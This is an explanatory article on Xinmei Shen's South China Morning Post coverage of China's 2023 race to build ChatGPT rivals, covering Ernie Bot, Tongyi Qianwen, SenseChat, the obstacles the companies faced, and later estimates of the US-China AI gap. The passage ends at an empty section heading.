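# Xinmei Shen's coverage of China's race to build ChatGPT rivals in 2023

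## Xinmei Shen, her newspaper and ChatGPT's absence from China

Xinmei Shen is a technology reporter who covered Chinese chatbots in 2023 for the South China Morning Post (SCMP), an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and several of China's largest technology companies spent the following year trying to produce a rival chatbot. Baidu, which runs the country's best-known search engine, unveiled Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023. In April, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group Alibaba began testing Tongyi Qianwen, and SenseTime, until then known mostly for image recognition, showed SenseChat. The first chatbots opened to the general public in China at the end of August, after the government had brought in rules for generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text, images, audio, video or code.

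Before 2023 Shen had written about video games, data rules and chips. She then contributed to three items on the chatbot race. On 17 February 2023 she hosted the South China Morning Post podcast episode *China, ChatGPT and the new AI tech revolution* with her colleagues Coco Feng and Ben Jiang. That spring she analysed Beijing's draft rules as a guest on another of the newspaper's episodes, *Who makes the rules for AI chatbots?* On 1 August she reported on Apple's China app store in *Apple removes over a hundred ChatGPT-like apps in China*. Her colleagues wrote many of the newspaper's best-known stories about the race.

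### The newspaper and its owner

The SCMP dates from 1903. Its technology desk writes largely for people outside mainland China. In Telum Media's interview *Telum Talks To... Zhou Xin, Technology Editor, South China Morning Post*, Zhou said that about a third of the readers of its technology news were in the United States, with Singapore and Hong Kong next. Zhou said these readers came for news of China's technology policies and major technology companies.

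Alibaba, one of those companies, has owned the SCMP since 2016, so in 2023 the newspaper was reporting on a contest in which its owner was competing. Its reporters disclosed this in their articles, usually in a few words. In February 2023, Feng's *Alibaba tests ChatGPT rival as Chinese tech giants like Baidu race* reported that Alibaba was testing a chatbot internally, and identified the company as "owner of the South China Morning Post" in the sentence quoting its spokeswoman. In September, the newspaper's *Alibaba opens AI model Tongyi Qianwen to public in competition with Baidu* disclosed the ownership in a separate sentence.

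Readers can't tell from a disclosure whether the tie affected the coverage, and the two stories leave slightly different impressions. Feng's included a comparison unfavourable to Alibaba, whose research institute, Damo Academy, had launched a language model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in 2021, a year after OpenAI released one with 175 billion. The September story relied on Alibaba's own material, including an article the company had posted on the messaging app WeChat and a letter to employees from its new chief executive, Eddie Wu Yongming. But it also named competing services that already had approval and mentioned recent staff upheaval at Alibaba's cloud business. None of this is evidence of slanted reporting, but tests by people with no connection to Alibaba would be a better guide to how good Tongyi Qianwen was in 2023.

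Alibaba still owned the South China Morning Post in June 2026. The topic page *Qwen*, which uses the later name of Tongyi Qianwen, described the paper's owner in the same words Feng had used three years earlier.

### What ChatGPT is

ChatGPT answers typed questions and instructions in ordinary language and can take account of what the user wrote earlier in the conversation. The South China Morning Post's topic page *ChatGPT and other generative AIs* describes it as "a large language model conversational bot". A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language.

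The prediction works in small steps. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any run of tokens, the model calculates a probability for each token that could come next:

P(next token | all the tokens so far)

After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a high probability and "cheese" a very low one. The program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text, and calculates again. It repeats this several hundred times to write an answer of a few paragraphs.

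Training improves the model's probabilities. The model receives a passage of real text and predicts the next token. The error is −log P(actual next token), which is zero if the model gave the right token a probability of 1 and grows as that probability shrinks. After each batch of text, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Over hundreds of billions of tokens, the model learns grammar, style and many facts, because all of these help it predict the next token.

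A model at this stage continues text rather than answering questions, so it may respond to a question with three more. OpenAI therefore trained it further. *ChatGPT grabs headlines but Chinese competitor to face censorship*, a February 2023 story by Jiang and Feng that also ran in South Korea's The Korea Times, outlines how OpenAI started from its GPT-3 family of models and fine-tuned with both supervised and reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, people write good answers to sample questions and the model learns to imitate them. In the reinforcement stage, people rank several answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the training software adjusts the chatbot towards answers that would rank well.

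ChatGPT first ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, and OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. Chinese companies compared their own models with these two for the rest of the year.

Two features of LLMs mattered a good deal in China. An LLM composes each reply afresh, so its developer has no fixed set of answers to check before release. This is awkward because the authorities there hold companies responsible for what appears on their services. An LLM can also produce fluent but false sentences, because its training rewards likely text.

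### Why ChatGPT was absent from China

OpenAI withheld ChatGPT from China from the start, and Chinese authorities put up barriers of their own, but a good many people there used it regardless. In January 2023 Fortune's Asia editor wrote from Hong Kong that he had not been able to try the program because OpenAI had not made it available there or on the mainland (Gordon, 2023, *ChatGPT is a salvo in a growing generative A.I. ‘arms race’*). In November the magazine described ChatGPT as "currently banned in China" (Fortune, 2023), which wrongly suggests that the Chinese government alone kept it out.

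ChatGPT was initially unavailable in China because OpenAI chose not to offer it there. About a week after the launch, Jiang reported in *OpenAI’s latest chatbot is sending Chinese users into a frenzy* that the service was officially unavailable to users in China and that registration required a foreign phone number. Gordon was unable to sign up in Hong Kong, and the mainland's internet filtering cannot explain this because it does not extend to the city. OpenAI has said little about its reasons. As late as July 2024, ABC News' *Hong Kong is testing out its own ChatGPT-style tool* noted that the company had not explained why it excluded certain territories.

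For a time, Chinese developers got around this by building products on OpenAI's models through its application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. In 2024 OpenAI moved to stop them. Wency Chen reported for the SCMP that the company had notified Chinese developers of tighter measures against access from "unsupported countries and territories", and the new blocks began on 9 July. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, did not follow. It told the newspaper that eligible customers in Hong Kong could still use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service, which ran them in data centres outside the city, and added that OpenAI "makes its own decisions" (the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft maintains AI services in Hong Kong, as OpenAI curbs API access*). Eligible customers in Hong Kong could therefore get the same models from one American company but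 not another, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a single ban.

OpenAI's restriction still holds in 2026. In June, its *ChatGPT Supported Countries* page listed Taiwan but not mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. OpenAI does not list the places excluded from its API, but any location missing from the list of supported ones is unsupported. Anyone who uses the services from an unsupported country, or offers access to them there, may lose their account, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* page. Customers who signed up elsewhere may also have trouble logging in while travelling in such a country.

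The Chinese government's part is less well documented. On 22 February 2023 Cissy Zhou reported in Nikkei Asia that regulators had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms, either directly or through third-party apps. Tencent runs WeChat, and Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, runs the payment app Alipay. Most Chinese smartphone users have at least one of the two, and both host small apps by outside developers, so such an instruction would close off the easiest way to resell ChatGPT to a mass audience. The evidence for the instruction is press reporting, which describes a limit on what two companies could offer, not a law against using ChatGPT. By the time of Zhou's report, OpenAI had been withholding the service from China for almost three months.

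GZERO Media's July 2024 article on the API cut-off, *OpenAI blocks access in China*, noted that China had also "long blocked access to the app" and that developers had used the API as a back door. Mainland users therefore faced both China's block and OpenAI's refusal to register them, and lifting either one in 2023 would have left the other in place.

People in mainland China still found ways to use ChatGPT. Jiang and Feng described users registering with foreign phone numbers and connecting through a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through a server in another country so that the user appears to be there. Others paid offshore services a fee per prompt to pass their questions to ChatGPT. By early 2023 tips on how to use the chatbot were circulating widely, according to Feng in *ChatGPT users in China test AI chatbot’s limits*, and some people were using it to produce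 professional content while others worried about their jobs. In December the typical requests had been lighter, such as haikus and emails.

Hong Kong users found their own ways to use ChatGPT, and in spring 2023 the South China Morning Post ran a podcast episode titled *ChatGPT is changing Hong Kong: but does Open AI or the government know?* The workarounds continued after the 2024 cut-off. In *As OpenAI blocks China, developers scramble to keep GPT access through VPNs*, Jiang found mainland developers still reaching the models through VPNs and third-party providers while planning to switch to domestic ones. These reports are good evidence that people got around the barriers, but they don't reliably indicate how many did.

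This partial access shaped the mood in which the Chinese companies started work. People in China who had tried ChatGPT or seen screenshots of it knew what it could do, but no company could legally sell it to them at scale. Introducing an SCMP newsletter on the subject in 2023, Matt Haldane wrote that Chinese users were excited but also frustrated, as people asked why China had not built such a chatbot first.

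### Who reported what

Several SCMP reporters covered the story, and readers can easily credit the wrong one. Before the first Chinese launches, Jiang and Feng described the obstacles to a domestic rival in *ChatGPT has grabbed headlines but developing a Chinese competitor will face censorship*. In March, Feng and Pan (2023) covered the Ernie Bot launch in *Baidu unveils China’s answer to ChatGPT with no live preview*. In *TikTok owner ByteDance is testing ChatGPT-like chatbot*, published in June, Feng reported on an internal experiment code-named "Grace", which ByteDance had built into its workplace software, Feishu.

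Tencent was later than its competitors. *Tencent unveils Hunyuan foundation AI model for enterprises* (Cao, 2023) covered a September launch for business customers only, while the company's public chatbot was still on hold. In October, *Baidu says AI chatbot Ernie now matches OpenAI's GPT-4* (Pan, 2023) reported the most ambitious Chinese claim of the year. Ann Cao and Daniel Ren wrote the SCMP's story on SenseTime's April launch, and Ben Jiang wrote the one on Ernie Bot's public debut.

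| Date | Subject | Reporter |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | ChatGPT's popularity among Chinese users | Ben Jiang |
| Early 2023 | How people in China were using ChatGPT | Coco Feng |
| February 2023 | Alibaba's internal chatbot test | Coco Feng |
| February 2023 | Obstacles to a Chinese rival | Ben Jiang and Coco Feng |
| 17 February 2023 | South China Morning Post podcast on the rush to build chatbots | Xinmei Shen (host), with Coco Feng and Ben Jiang |
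| March 2023 | Launch of Ernie Bot | Coco Feng and Che Pan |
| April 2023 | Launch of SenseTime's SenseChat | Ann Cao and Daniel Ren |
| Spring 2023 | South China Morning Post podcast on rules for chatbots | Holly Chik (host), with Xinmei Shen as a guest |
| June 2023 | ByteDance's chatbot test | Coco Feng |
| 1 August 2023 | Apple's removal of ChatGPT-like apps | Xinmei Shen |
| August 2023 | Public debut of Ernie Bot | Ben Jiang |
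| September 2023 | Tencent's Hunyuan model | Ann Cao |
| October 2023 | Baidu's claim to match GPT-4 | Che Pan |

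## The February 2023 podcast on the rush to announce chatbots

On 17 February 2023 Shen interviewed Coco Feng and Ben Jiang, who were both in Beijing, for a 21-minute episode of the South China Morning Post's *Inside China* podcast. According to the newspaper's short description, they discussed the "AI tech gold rush", the effect of China's censorship system, and why working in Chinese is harder for AI. The episode appears to have no published transcript, and the description doesn't attribute a particular opinion to any of the three.

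The description names Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba as the main competitors. None of them had a publicly available chatbot when the episode came out.

### What companies had announced

Baidu had the firmest plan. It announced Ernie Bot on 7 February and expected to finish internal testing in March, as Jiang reported in *ChatGPT in China*. Baidu said more than a hundred companies had already expressed interest in building the chatbot into their services. Ernie Bot was named after a language-processing framework that Baidu had launched in early 2019. A person familiar with the plan told Reuters that Baidu would offer the chatbot as a separate application first and add its answers to search results later. According to the Reuters story, which BusinessLIVE (2023) carried, Baidu had also rushed out a "metaverse" platform in late 2021, to widespread criticism.

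On 8 February, Alibaba confirmed that it was testing a chatbot internally, after a Chinese newspaper reported that employees were trying it out. The company wouldn't comment on the newspaper's suggestion that it might add the technology to its workplace app, DingTalk (Horwitz and Goh, 2023, *Alibaba tests ChatGPT-style tool as AI buzz intensifies*).

Tencent had the least to show. On 9 February it said only that it was researching the technology, and it repeated this when Reuters asked about a chatbot team later that month (Deccan Herald, *China's Tencent sets up team to develop ChatGPT-like product*). After the podcast, Deng reported in *Tencent’s ChatGPT rival gets special task force of executives* that the team was working on a project called HunyuanAide, led by Zhang Zhengyou, the head of Tencent's AI Lab.

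Many other companies made announcements of some kind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Tracking the Race to Develop Generative AI Technologies in China* lists these:

| Company | Position in February 2023 |
|---|---|
| JD.com (e-commerce) | Planned ChatJD, a platform for retail, finance and other industries |
| Qihoo 360 (internet security) | Promised a demo "as soon as possible" |
| NetEase (games) | Expected its education subsidiary to demonstrate a tool for speaking and writing practice |
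| iFlytek (speech technology) | Planned to use related technology in a learning device |
| ByteDance (owner of TikTok) | Had reportedly begun research; a representative of its headset subsidiary said it had no explicit plan for a ChatGPT competitor |
| Kuaishou (short video) | Said it was researching language models |
| Huawei (telecommunications) | Had patented a related system but named no product |

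At least one Chinese chatbot had launched and gone offline before Shen's podcast. Yuanyu Intelligent, a start-up in Hangzhou, had released ChatYuan as a small app inside WeChat. Global Voices' *Will Chinese advanced AI chatbots survive China’s online censorship?* (2023) dates the launch to 3 February and says the service lasted six days, while Jiang and Feng put the launch in January.

Beijing's city government joined the rush on 13 February by promising to help local companies develop models like OpenAI's GPT-3 and to support open-source software for them, Jiang reported in *Beijing leads China with the most number of AI firms*. The city had 1,048 "core" AI companies at the time. Jiang put this at more than a third of the national total, while the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Industry Ranks First in Five Aspects Nationwide* (2023) gives 29%.

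### Share prices

Shares in Baidu and Alibaba rose before either company had released its chatbot. Baidu's Hong Kong shares rose 15.6% on the day it announced Ernie Bot, to their highest close in almost a year (Liu, 2023, *Baidu Nears 12-Month High After Revealing Plan to Launch ChatGPT-Like Bot*). Alibaba's US-listed shares rose 3.2% before the market opened on the day it confirmed its test.

Shares in smaller companies gained far more. By 8 February, Beijing Haitian Ruisheng Science Technology had risen 217% since the start of the year and CloudWalk Technology as much as 128%, according to Reuters' *Chinese state media, AI companies warn of risks in ChatGPT stock frenzy* (2023). The next day, the state-backed Securities Times warned on its front page about speculation in "fake concepts", and the shares fell back. A slump in the shares of Google's owner, Alphabet, may have contributed to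 the fall. Its chatbot had just given out inaccurate information.

Regulators had also asked the companies for explanations. Haitian Ruisheng said that it had no revenue from ChatGPT-style products and no relationship with OpenAI. It expected its 2022 profit to fall by about half. Qihoo 360 said that its technology was at an early stage and used only internally, and that it couldn't say when it might sell a product.

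### Language

In their own article that month, Jiang and Feng named language, data, cost and censorship as obstacles to a Chinese rival. Communications Today also published a full version, titled *Can China develop a ChatGPT rival?*. The podcast covered language and censorship too, but the article doesn't show what the two reporters said on air.

The article mentions structural differences between English and Chinese but doesn't explain them. One well-known difficulty is that written Chinese has no spaces between words, so software has to work out where each word ends. The characters 研究生命, for instance, can be divided to mean "study life" or "a graduate student's fate". A language model can usually resolve such cases from context. In early 2023, OpenAI's software, designed mostly around English, also split Chinese text into more tokens, which made each sentence more expensive to process.

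By June 2026, Chinese models had largely caught up with American ones in everyday Chinese conversation and were sometimes better, according to Huxiu's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), so language has not proved a lasting obstacle. The assessment relies mainly on download figures and users' experience.

### Training data

Xu Liang, the founder of Yuanyu Intelligent, told Jiang and Feng that China's open-source community was less developed than the West's. This mattered because OpenAI had built ChatGPT with tools that other researchers had shared freely, including the Transformer, the design used in nearly all LLMs. China's limits on online discussion also left developers with less text for training their models.

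Xu, a founder, roughly estimated that ChatYuan could meet up to 70% of users' requirements, while ChatGPT could complete 90% of the tasks it received. A shortage of data is only one possible reason for the difference. ChatYuan's models had more than 10 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3, so size alone might account for much of the gap. Xu planned a version with more than 100 billion parameters.

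The open-source situation described in this prediction has since reversed. Huxiu cites a 2026 report from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, which found that Chinese models made up about 41% of the site's downloads over the past year. Data is still a weakness, but in a different form. Huxiu attributes part of the remaining American lead to the records US companies have gathered of people around the world using their products for real work.

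### Running costs

A chatbot runs its model for every question, so its costs grow with use. Li Di, chief executive of the Microsoft spin-off Xiaoice, put the cost of a ChatGPT query at a few US cents. He estimated that a similar service would cost his company millions of dollars a day. Jiang and Feng quoted him as saying, "Hiring a human to handle queries might cost less." At three cents a query, $3 million would cover 100 million queries.

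Li's estimate of three cents a query may have been too high. *The Inference Cost of Search Disruption*, a 2023 report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that ChatGPT cost 0.36 cents a query in computing hardware, roughly an eighth of Li's figure. The report put the daily total at $694,444, which implies about 193 million queries a day. Both estimates came from outside OpenAI, and SemiAnalysis had to assume the size and design of the model. Even its lower figure comes to about $250 million a year, which a company of Baidu's size could have paid but a start-up like Yuanyu hardly could. OpenAI had raised US$11 billion by then.

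Cost has since become a strength for Chinese companies. They now take a leaner approach, while American companies spend heavily on computing power, according to Bloomberg Intelligence research reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The analysts add that the leaner approach may sacrifice some performance.

### Censorship

Censorship can limit both the text a chatbot learns from and the answers it gives. Dahlia Peterson, a research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was more concerned about the answers. She told the newspaper that even if Chinese companies could train on data from around the world, the authorities were unlikely to let them use politically sensitive material in replies. Her colleague Hanna Dohmen argued that excessive restrictions could hold back commercial use and innovation.

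Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied that OpenAI had practised a form of "censorship" too. It had trained ChatGPT to avoid sensitive topics, including politics and religion, and he expected Chinese companies to use similar methods.

Ding was right that the fine-tuning that steers a chatbot away from instructions for making weapons can also steer it away from Chinese politics. But OpenAI chose its own limits and could tolerate some failures, while a Chinese company could lose its product over them. ChatYuan went offline after the authorities said such services needed closer checks on their content. Xu said his company would need more layers of filtering as well as human moderators. Similarly, Tencent's messaging service QQ dropped Xiaoice in 2017 after the chatbot gave answers critical of the government.

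In an interview for *Why China has yet to release a rival to ChatGPT* (Matsakis, 2023), Graham Webster, who edited Stanford University's DigiChina Project, doubted that any filter would hold for long. He wondered how soon someone would get Ernie Bot to produce something politically forbidden. Baidu had reportedly trained the model on Chinese and English material from inside and outside China's firewall, which eased the shortage of text but made the answers harder to control.

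Peterson's prediction has held up better than Dohmen's. Chinese models still censor political subjects, yet companies such as DeepSeek compete successfully abroad, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026).

### Chips

In *China’s ChatGPT ambitions must overcome US trade restrictions on advanced AI chips*, Lilian Zhang and Ann Cao added a fifth obstacle, limited access to advanced chips, from a developers' conference in Shanghai. LLMs need chips that can do many calculations at once, and the usual choice was Nvidia's A100, which the US government barred Nvidia from selling to China in 2022. They reported that Zheng Weimin, a professor at Tsinghua University, estimated China would need tens of thousands of A100s to build its own ChatGPT. Yang Fan, a co-founder of SenseTime, said the price of an A100 had risen 50% in two weeks.

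Other estimates were close to Zheng's. Pan reported in *Tech war* that the research firm TrendForce thought a company might need more than 30,000 A100s to offer a GPT model commercially. The head of the AI company Megvii said in a March 2023 interview for Caixin's *China’s AI Charge Part 3* (2023) that China had only about 40,000. If both numbers were right, one successful service would have used three-quarters of the country's supply, and at least three large companies wanted to run one.

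Pan quoted an anonymous entrepreneur who proposed making up the difference by using more of the weaker chips. Developers can divide training among many processors, but the processors must constantly exchange results, so each one added brings a smaller gain. Software was another difficulty. Zhang Yaling, the founder of the Shanghai chip company Enflame, told Zhang and Cao that China still depended heavily on the programs developers use to run AI on Nvidia's chips.

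Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace was less worried. He told Matsakis that the export controls were unlikely to put China at a significant disadvantage over the next few years, and that it could probably recreate something like ChatGPT fairly quickly, though not quite as well. Baidu unveiled Ernie Bot a month later.

Chips remain the most serious of the five obstacles in 2026. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that new US rules will restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced chips and to data centres abroad, and that Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays.

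The shortage has never been complete, partly because some restricted chips get past the controls. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity have ended up in China. Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in third countries, often in Southeast Asia (China Money Network, *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips*, 2026).

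Chinese chipmakers have improved as well. Huawei and other domestic suppliers have overtaken Nvidia in China, where Nvidia once had about 95% of the market, according to AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). The food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, as Gul noted in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026). Zheng had assumed that a Chinese ChatGPT would need Nvidia's hardware, which was reasonable in 2023.

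## The spring launches and the claimed gap with US models

Baidu unveiled Ernie Bot on schedule in Beijing on 16 March 2023, the day after OpenAI launched GPT-4. Baidu's founder and chief executive, Robin Li Yanhong, spoke for about half an hour. Feng and Pan reported that his slides showed the bot writing company slogans, solving maths problems and generating audio and video. Li played recordings of the bot instead of using it live. In them, according to Semafor, it answered questions about the science-fiction novel *The Three-Body Problem* and solved a logic puzzle.

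A recording shows that a program gave a good answer once, but not how many attempts it took. Baidu had reason to be careful after the costly error by Google's chatbot in February. Ernie Bot may also not have been ready. Semafor cited a Wall Street Journal report that the bot was still struggling with basic functions earlier in March and that some employees were selling their shares.

Li admitted on stage that Ernie Bot was not perfect. He said Baidu was unveiling it anyway "because the market demands it", according to The Decoder's *Between censorship and innovation* (2023). Companies and individuals could register for an invite-only test, but it wasn't clear when they would get access. Baidu wasn't yet letting journalists try the bot. More than 600 organisations had signed up to build it into their services, including a temple in Zhengzhou.

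### The fall and rebound in Baidu's shares

Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell by as much as 10% during the talk on Thursday and closed at HK$125.1, down 6.4% from about HK$134 on Wednesday. The next morning they jumped 15% as favourable reviews appeared online, Feng reported in *Baidu's ChatGPT alternative gets positive reviews for handling of Chinese translations* (2023). That took the price to about HK$144, though Ernie Bot can hardly have changed much in two days.

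Share prices move when investors change their earnings expectations for a company, and a model's ability is only one influence on those expectations. After Baidu's shares rose in February, investors expected a good launch and sold when they saw a cautious one. The Hong Kong market was also falling that Thursday. Chinese state media had warned about AI share prices in February, and on 10 April the Economic Daily reported "signs of a valuation bubble" (Gordon, 2023, *Beijing state media warns against 'excessive hype' around A.I*).

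### What the first testers found

The reviews behind the rebound were favourable but mixed. Citigroup's analysts wrote that Ernie Bot could answer most complicated and even absurd questions. A blogger called Web3SkyCity had Ernie Bot and GPT-4 translate famous lines by Shakespeare and Robert Frost, and preferred Ernie Bot's Chinese translations. GPT-4 did better from Chinese into English. But famous lines are a poor test, because published translations exist and a model may have learned them in training. The news portal Sina found that Ernie Bot could give the next day's weather, which ChatGPT could not, but that ChatGPT was better at general knowledge and computer code.

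The South China Morning Post also ran a side-by-side test, described in Feng's *ChatGPT vs Ernie Bot*, asking both chatbots about politics, economics and celebrities. Asked whether China was a democratic nation, Ernie Bot replied that it "hasn't learned how to answer this question yet". ChatGPT answered that China held local elections but that the Communist Party had ultimate authority, and that the system did not count as democratic by international standards. Ernie Bot would briefly introduce Chinese political figures, but when a prompt named Xi Jinping or Mao Zedong, it told the user to start a new conversation. ChatGPT took follow-up questions on the same people. Ernie Bot did better on recent events because ChatGPT's information stopped in 2021.

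Neither difference is strong evidence about the underlying models. Ernie Bot probably refused questions more because of Baidu's restrictions than because it lacked knowledge. It did better on recent events because it had access to current information, which a developer can add to a weaker or a stronger model. The newspaper, which called the exercise a "random test", also questioned ChatGPT in English and Ernie Bot in Chinese, so each chatbot worked in its stronger language and answered differently worded questions. A fairer test would ask both chatbots every question several times in each language and have graders mark the answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them.

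### Alibaba and SenseTime in April

Alibaba's launch was much quieter. Its cloud division announced Tongyi Qianwen in a WeChat post on 7 April and opened it to invited corporate clients, as Jiang reported in *Alibaba unveils ChatGPT alternative Tongyi Qianwen under cloud services*. A few media outlets could also try it, according to TechNode (2023). Alibaba didn't immediately answer questions from the newspaper it owns. The chatbot's website called it a "productivity assistant and idea generator" without describing its functions.

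Alibaba formally presented its model on 11 April. Like Baidu, it used a filmed demonstration, in which the model drafted invitation letters, summarised meeting notes and gave make-up advice (DW's *Chinese tech giant Alibaba to release ChatGPT rival*, 2023). Alibaba planned to add the model first to DingTalk and its Tmall Genie smart-home devices, and later to all its services. DingTalk users would be able to photograph a sketch of an idea and have the software turn it into a small app.

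Alibaba planned to sell mainly cloud computing. Alibaba Cloud (2023) offered clients access to Tongyi Qianwen on its servers and help in fine-tuning a version on their own data, which would spare them the cost of training a model from scratch. Business customers and developers in China could apply to test the model. On the same day, the company announced cheaper computing and storage plans.

SenseTime gave the only live demonstration of the three, at its data centre in Shanghai on 10 April. Gordon reported that the company's chief executive, Xu Li, prompted its chatbot, SenseChat, to write an email, tell a story and write code. SenseChat was part of SenseNova, a family of models that could also generate images and animate a digital figure from a person's movements. A live demonstration is harder to polish than a recorded one, but Xu's team could still choose prompts it knew would work.

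Xu described the business as a "supermarket" of large models. Cao and Ren report in *Chinese AI firm SenseTime launches ChatGPT rival SenseNova* that he expected chatbots in China to spread among business customers before consumer companies adopted them, and that he named e-commerce operators and video-game developers as possible clients.

For such customers, a general comparison with ChatGPT may not have mattered much. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who had commented on censorship in February, suggested that Chinese companies might need to sell the technology only in certain industries. The venture capital firm Leonis Capital argued that training a model on plenty of data from one industry could often make up for its weaker general abilities. The China Project's *How good is Ernie, China's answer to ChatGPT?* reported both views.

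### Claims about the gap in 2023

That spring, Li said the gap between Ernie Bot and ChatGPT was "maybe two months at most", according to The China Project. He cited no test, and it is unclear whether he meant the time since ChatGPT had the same ability or the time Ernie Bot would need to catch up. The newsletter writer scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that people usually mean the first. ChatGPT had been public for three and a half months when Baidu unveiled Ernie Bot, so in that sense Li was claiming that Ernie Bot already equalled the original ChatGPT. He may have meant only that Baidu needed two more months of work.

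A detailed review on the question-and-answer site Zhihu was less flattering, giving Ernie Bot 65 out of 100 and GPT-4 90. The reviewer thought Ernie Bot was fast and might even beat GPT-3.5 at maths, but that its answers were often clunky and its coding help rudimentary. The scores are one person's judgement on a scale they devised themselves. Part of the disagreement with Li may come from which model Ernie Bot was compared with, since most ChatGPT users were still on GPT-3.5 and only paying subscribers had GPT-4.

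In late June, Baidu said that its new model, Ernie 3.5, had beaten GPT-3.5 overall and GPT-4 on several Chinese-language abilities. The South China Morning Post reported in *Baidu says latest version of Ernie Bot has surpassed ChatGPT 3.5* that this time Baidu cited test results, which came from China Science Daily, a state-run newspaper. China Science Daily had used sets of exam questions, including AGIEval, which draws on standardised exams written for people, and C-Eval, which has thousands of multiple-choice questions in Chinese across 52 subjects.

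Exam scores are easier to check than Li's remark, but past exam papers and their answers are often online and may have been in a model's training data. Multiple-choice questions also leave out much of what people use a chatbot for, such as writing a letter or keeping track of a long conversation. And Baidu chose which results to publicise. The claim to have passed GPT-3.5 is plausible, given that OpenAI's model had been out for seven months. The claim about GPT-4 covered only some tasks in Chinese.

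On 17 October Li dropped these limits when he introduced Ernie 4, saying that its general abilities were "by no means inferior compared to GPT-4", Pan reported. This time he used the chatbot live, asking it about buying property, setting it maths problems and having it write a novel set in the world of ancient martial arts, according to Fortune's *Baidu claims its Ernie AI chatbot is now as good as ChatGPT* (2023). The demonstration was better than the one in March, but Li picked the questions, and a few good answers can't establish that two models are equal. Investors seem to have been unimpressed, as Baidu's shares fell about 1.5% that day.

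About six weeks later, Pan took a different view from Li's. In *OpenAI's ChatGPT took the AI world by storm a year ago* (Pan, 2023), an article for ChatGPT's first anniversary, he wrote that US companies still led the field, and the headline described China as "still playing catch-up". By then China had more than 100 large language models, and OpenAI had moved on to GPT-4 Turbo. This was Pan's judgement as a reporter, and he ran no tests of his own.

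Later measurements support Pan's view. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score for each model. For any given day, it takes the best Chinese model's score and calculates how long ago the best US model scored no higher. By this method, no Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release. That is the widest gap Epoch has recorded. On the day of Li's October claim, the gap was at least seven months. This is strong evidence against the claim if Epoch's data include Ernie 4, and weaker evidence otherwise.

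Baidu kept making such comparisons. In March 2024 Li said that Ernie beat GPT-4 at classical Chinese poetry. The South China Morning Post (2024) noted that online users had criticised the company's repeated claims.

### The gap in 2026

The most detailed recent estimate of the gap comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) reported that V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese start-up DeepSeek, was about eight months behind the best US models. It was the strongest Chinese model CAISI had tested and performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025.

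CAISI used a method from educational testing, treating the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. It assumed that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results, and put the abilities on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, this predicts a success rate of about 75% for Opus 4.6 and 93% for GPT-5.5.

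DeepSeek's own test results implied a gap of only about two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference between that figure and CAISI's estimate. On one mathematics competition, DeepSeek V4 got 97% and GPT-5.5 got 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 got 44% and GPT-5.5 got 78%. CAISI's estimate is probably the better one, because DeepSeek can't have trained on unpublished questions and CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results. But CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the answer, and outsiders can't rerun the unpublished tests.

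Other estimates from 2026 are smaller. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this lag roughly indicates the gap between China and the US. In July, DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) also put China a few months behind.

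Several organisations give the gap as a percentage instead. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7% in April 2026, compared with 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence reported a record low of 6% for June, down from 9% in May (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3%, also as a record low. The 6% low in June is consistent with 2.7% in April only if the two organisations were measuring different things. Percentage gaps are also small when models all score near the top of a test, as they did on CAISI's mathematics questions, so a gap of 3% is compatible with a lag of several months.

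### Baidu's lost lead and the companies now in front

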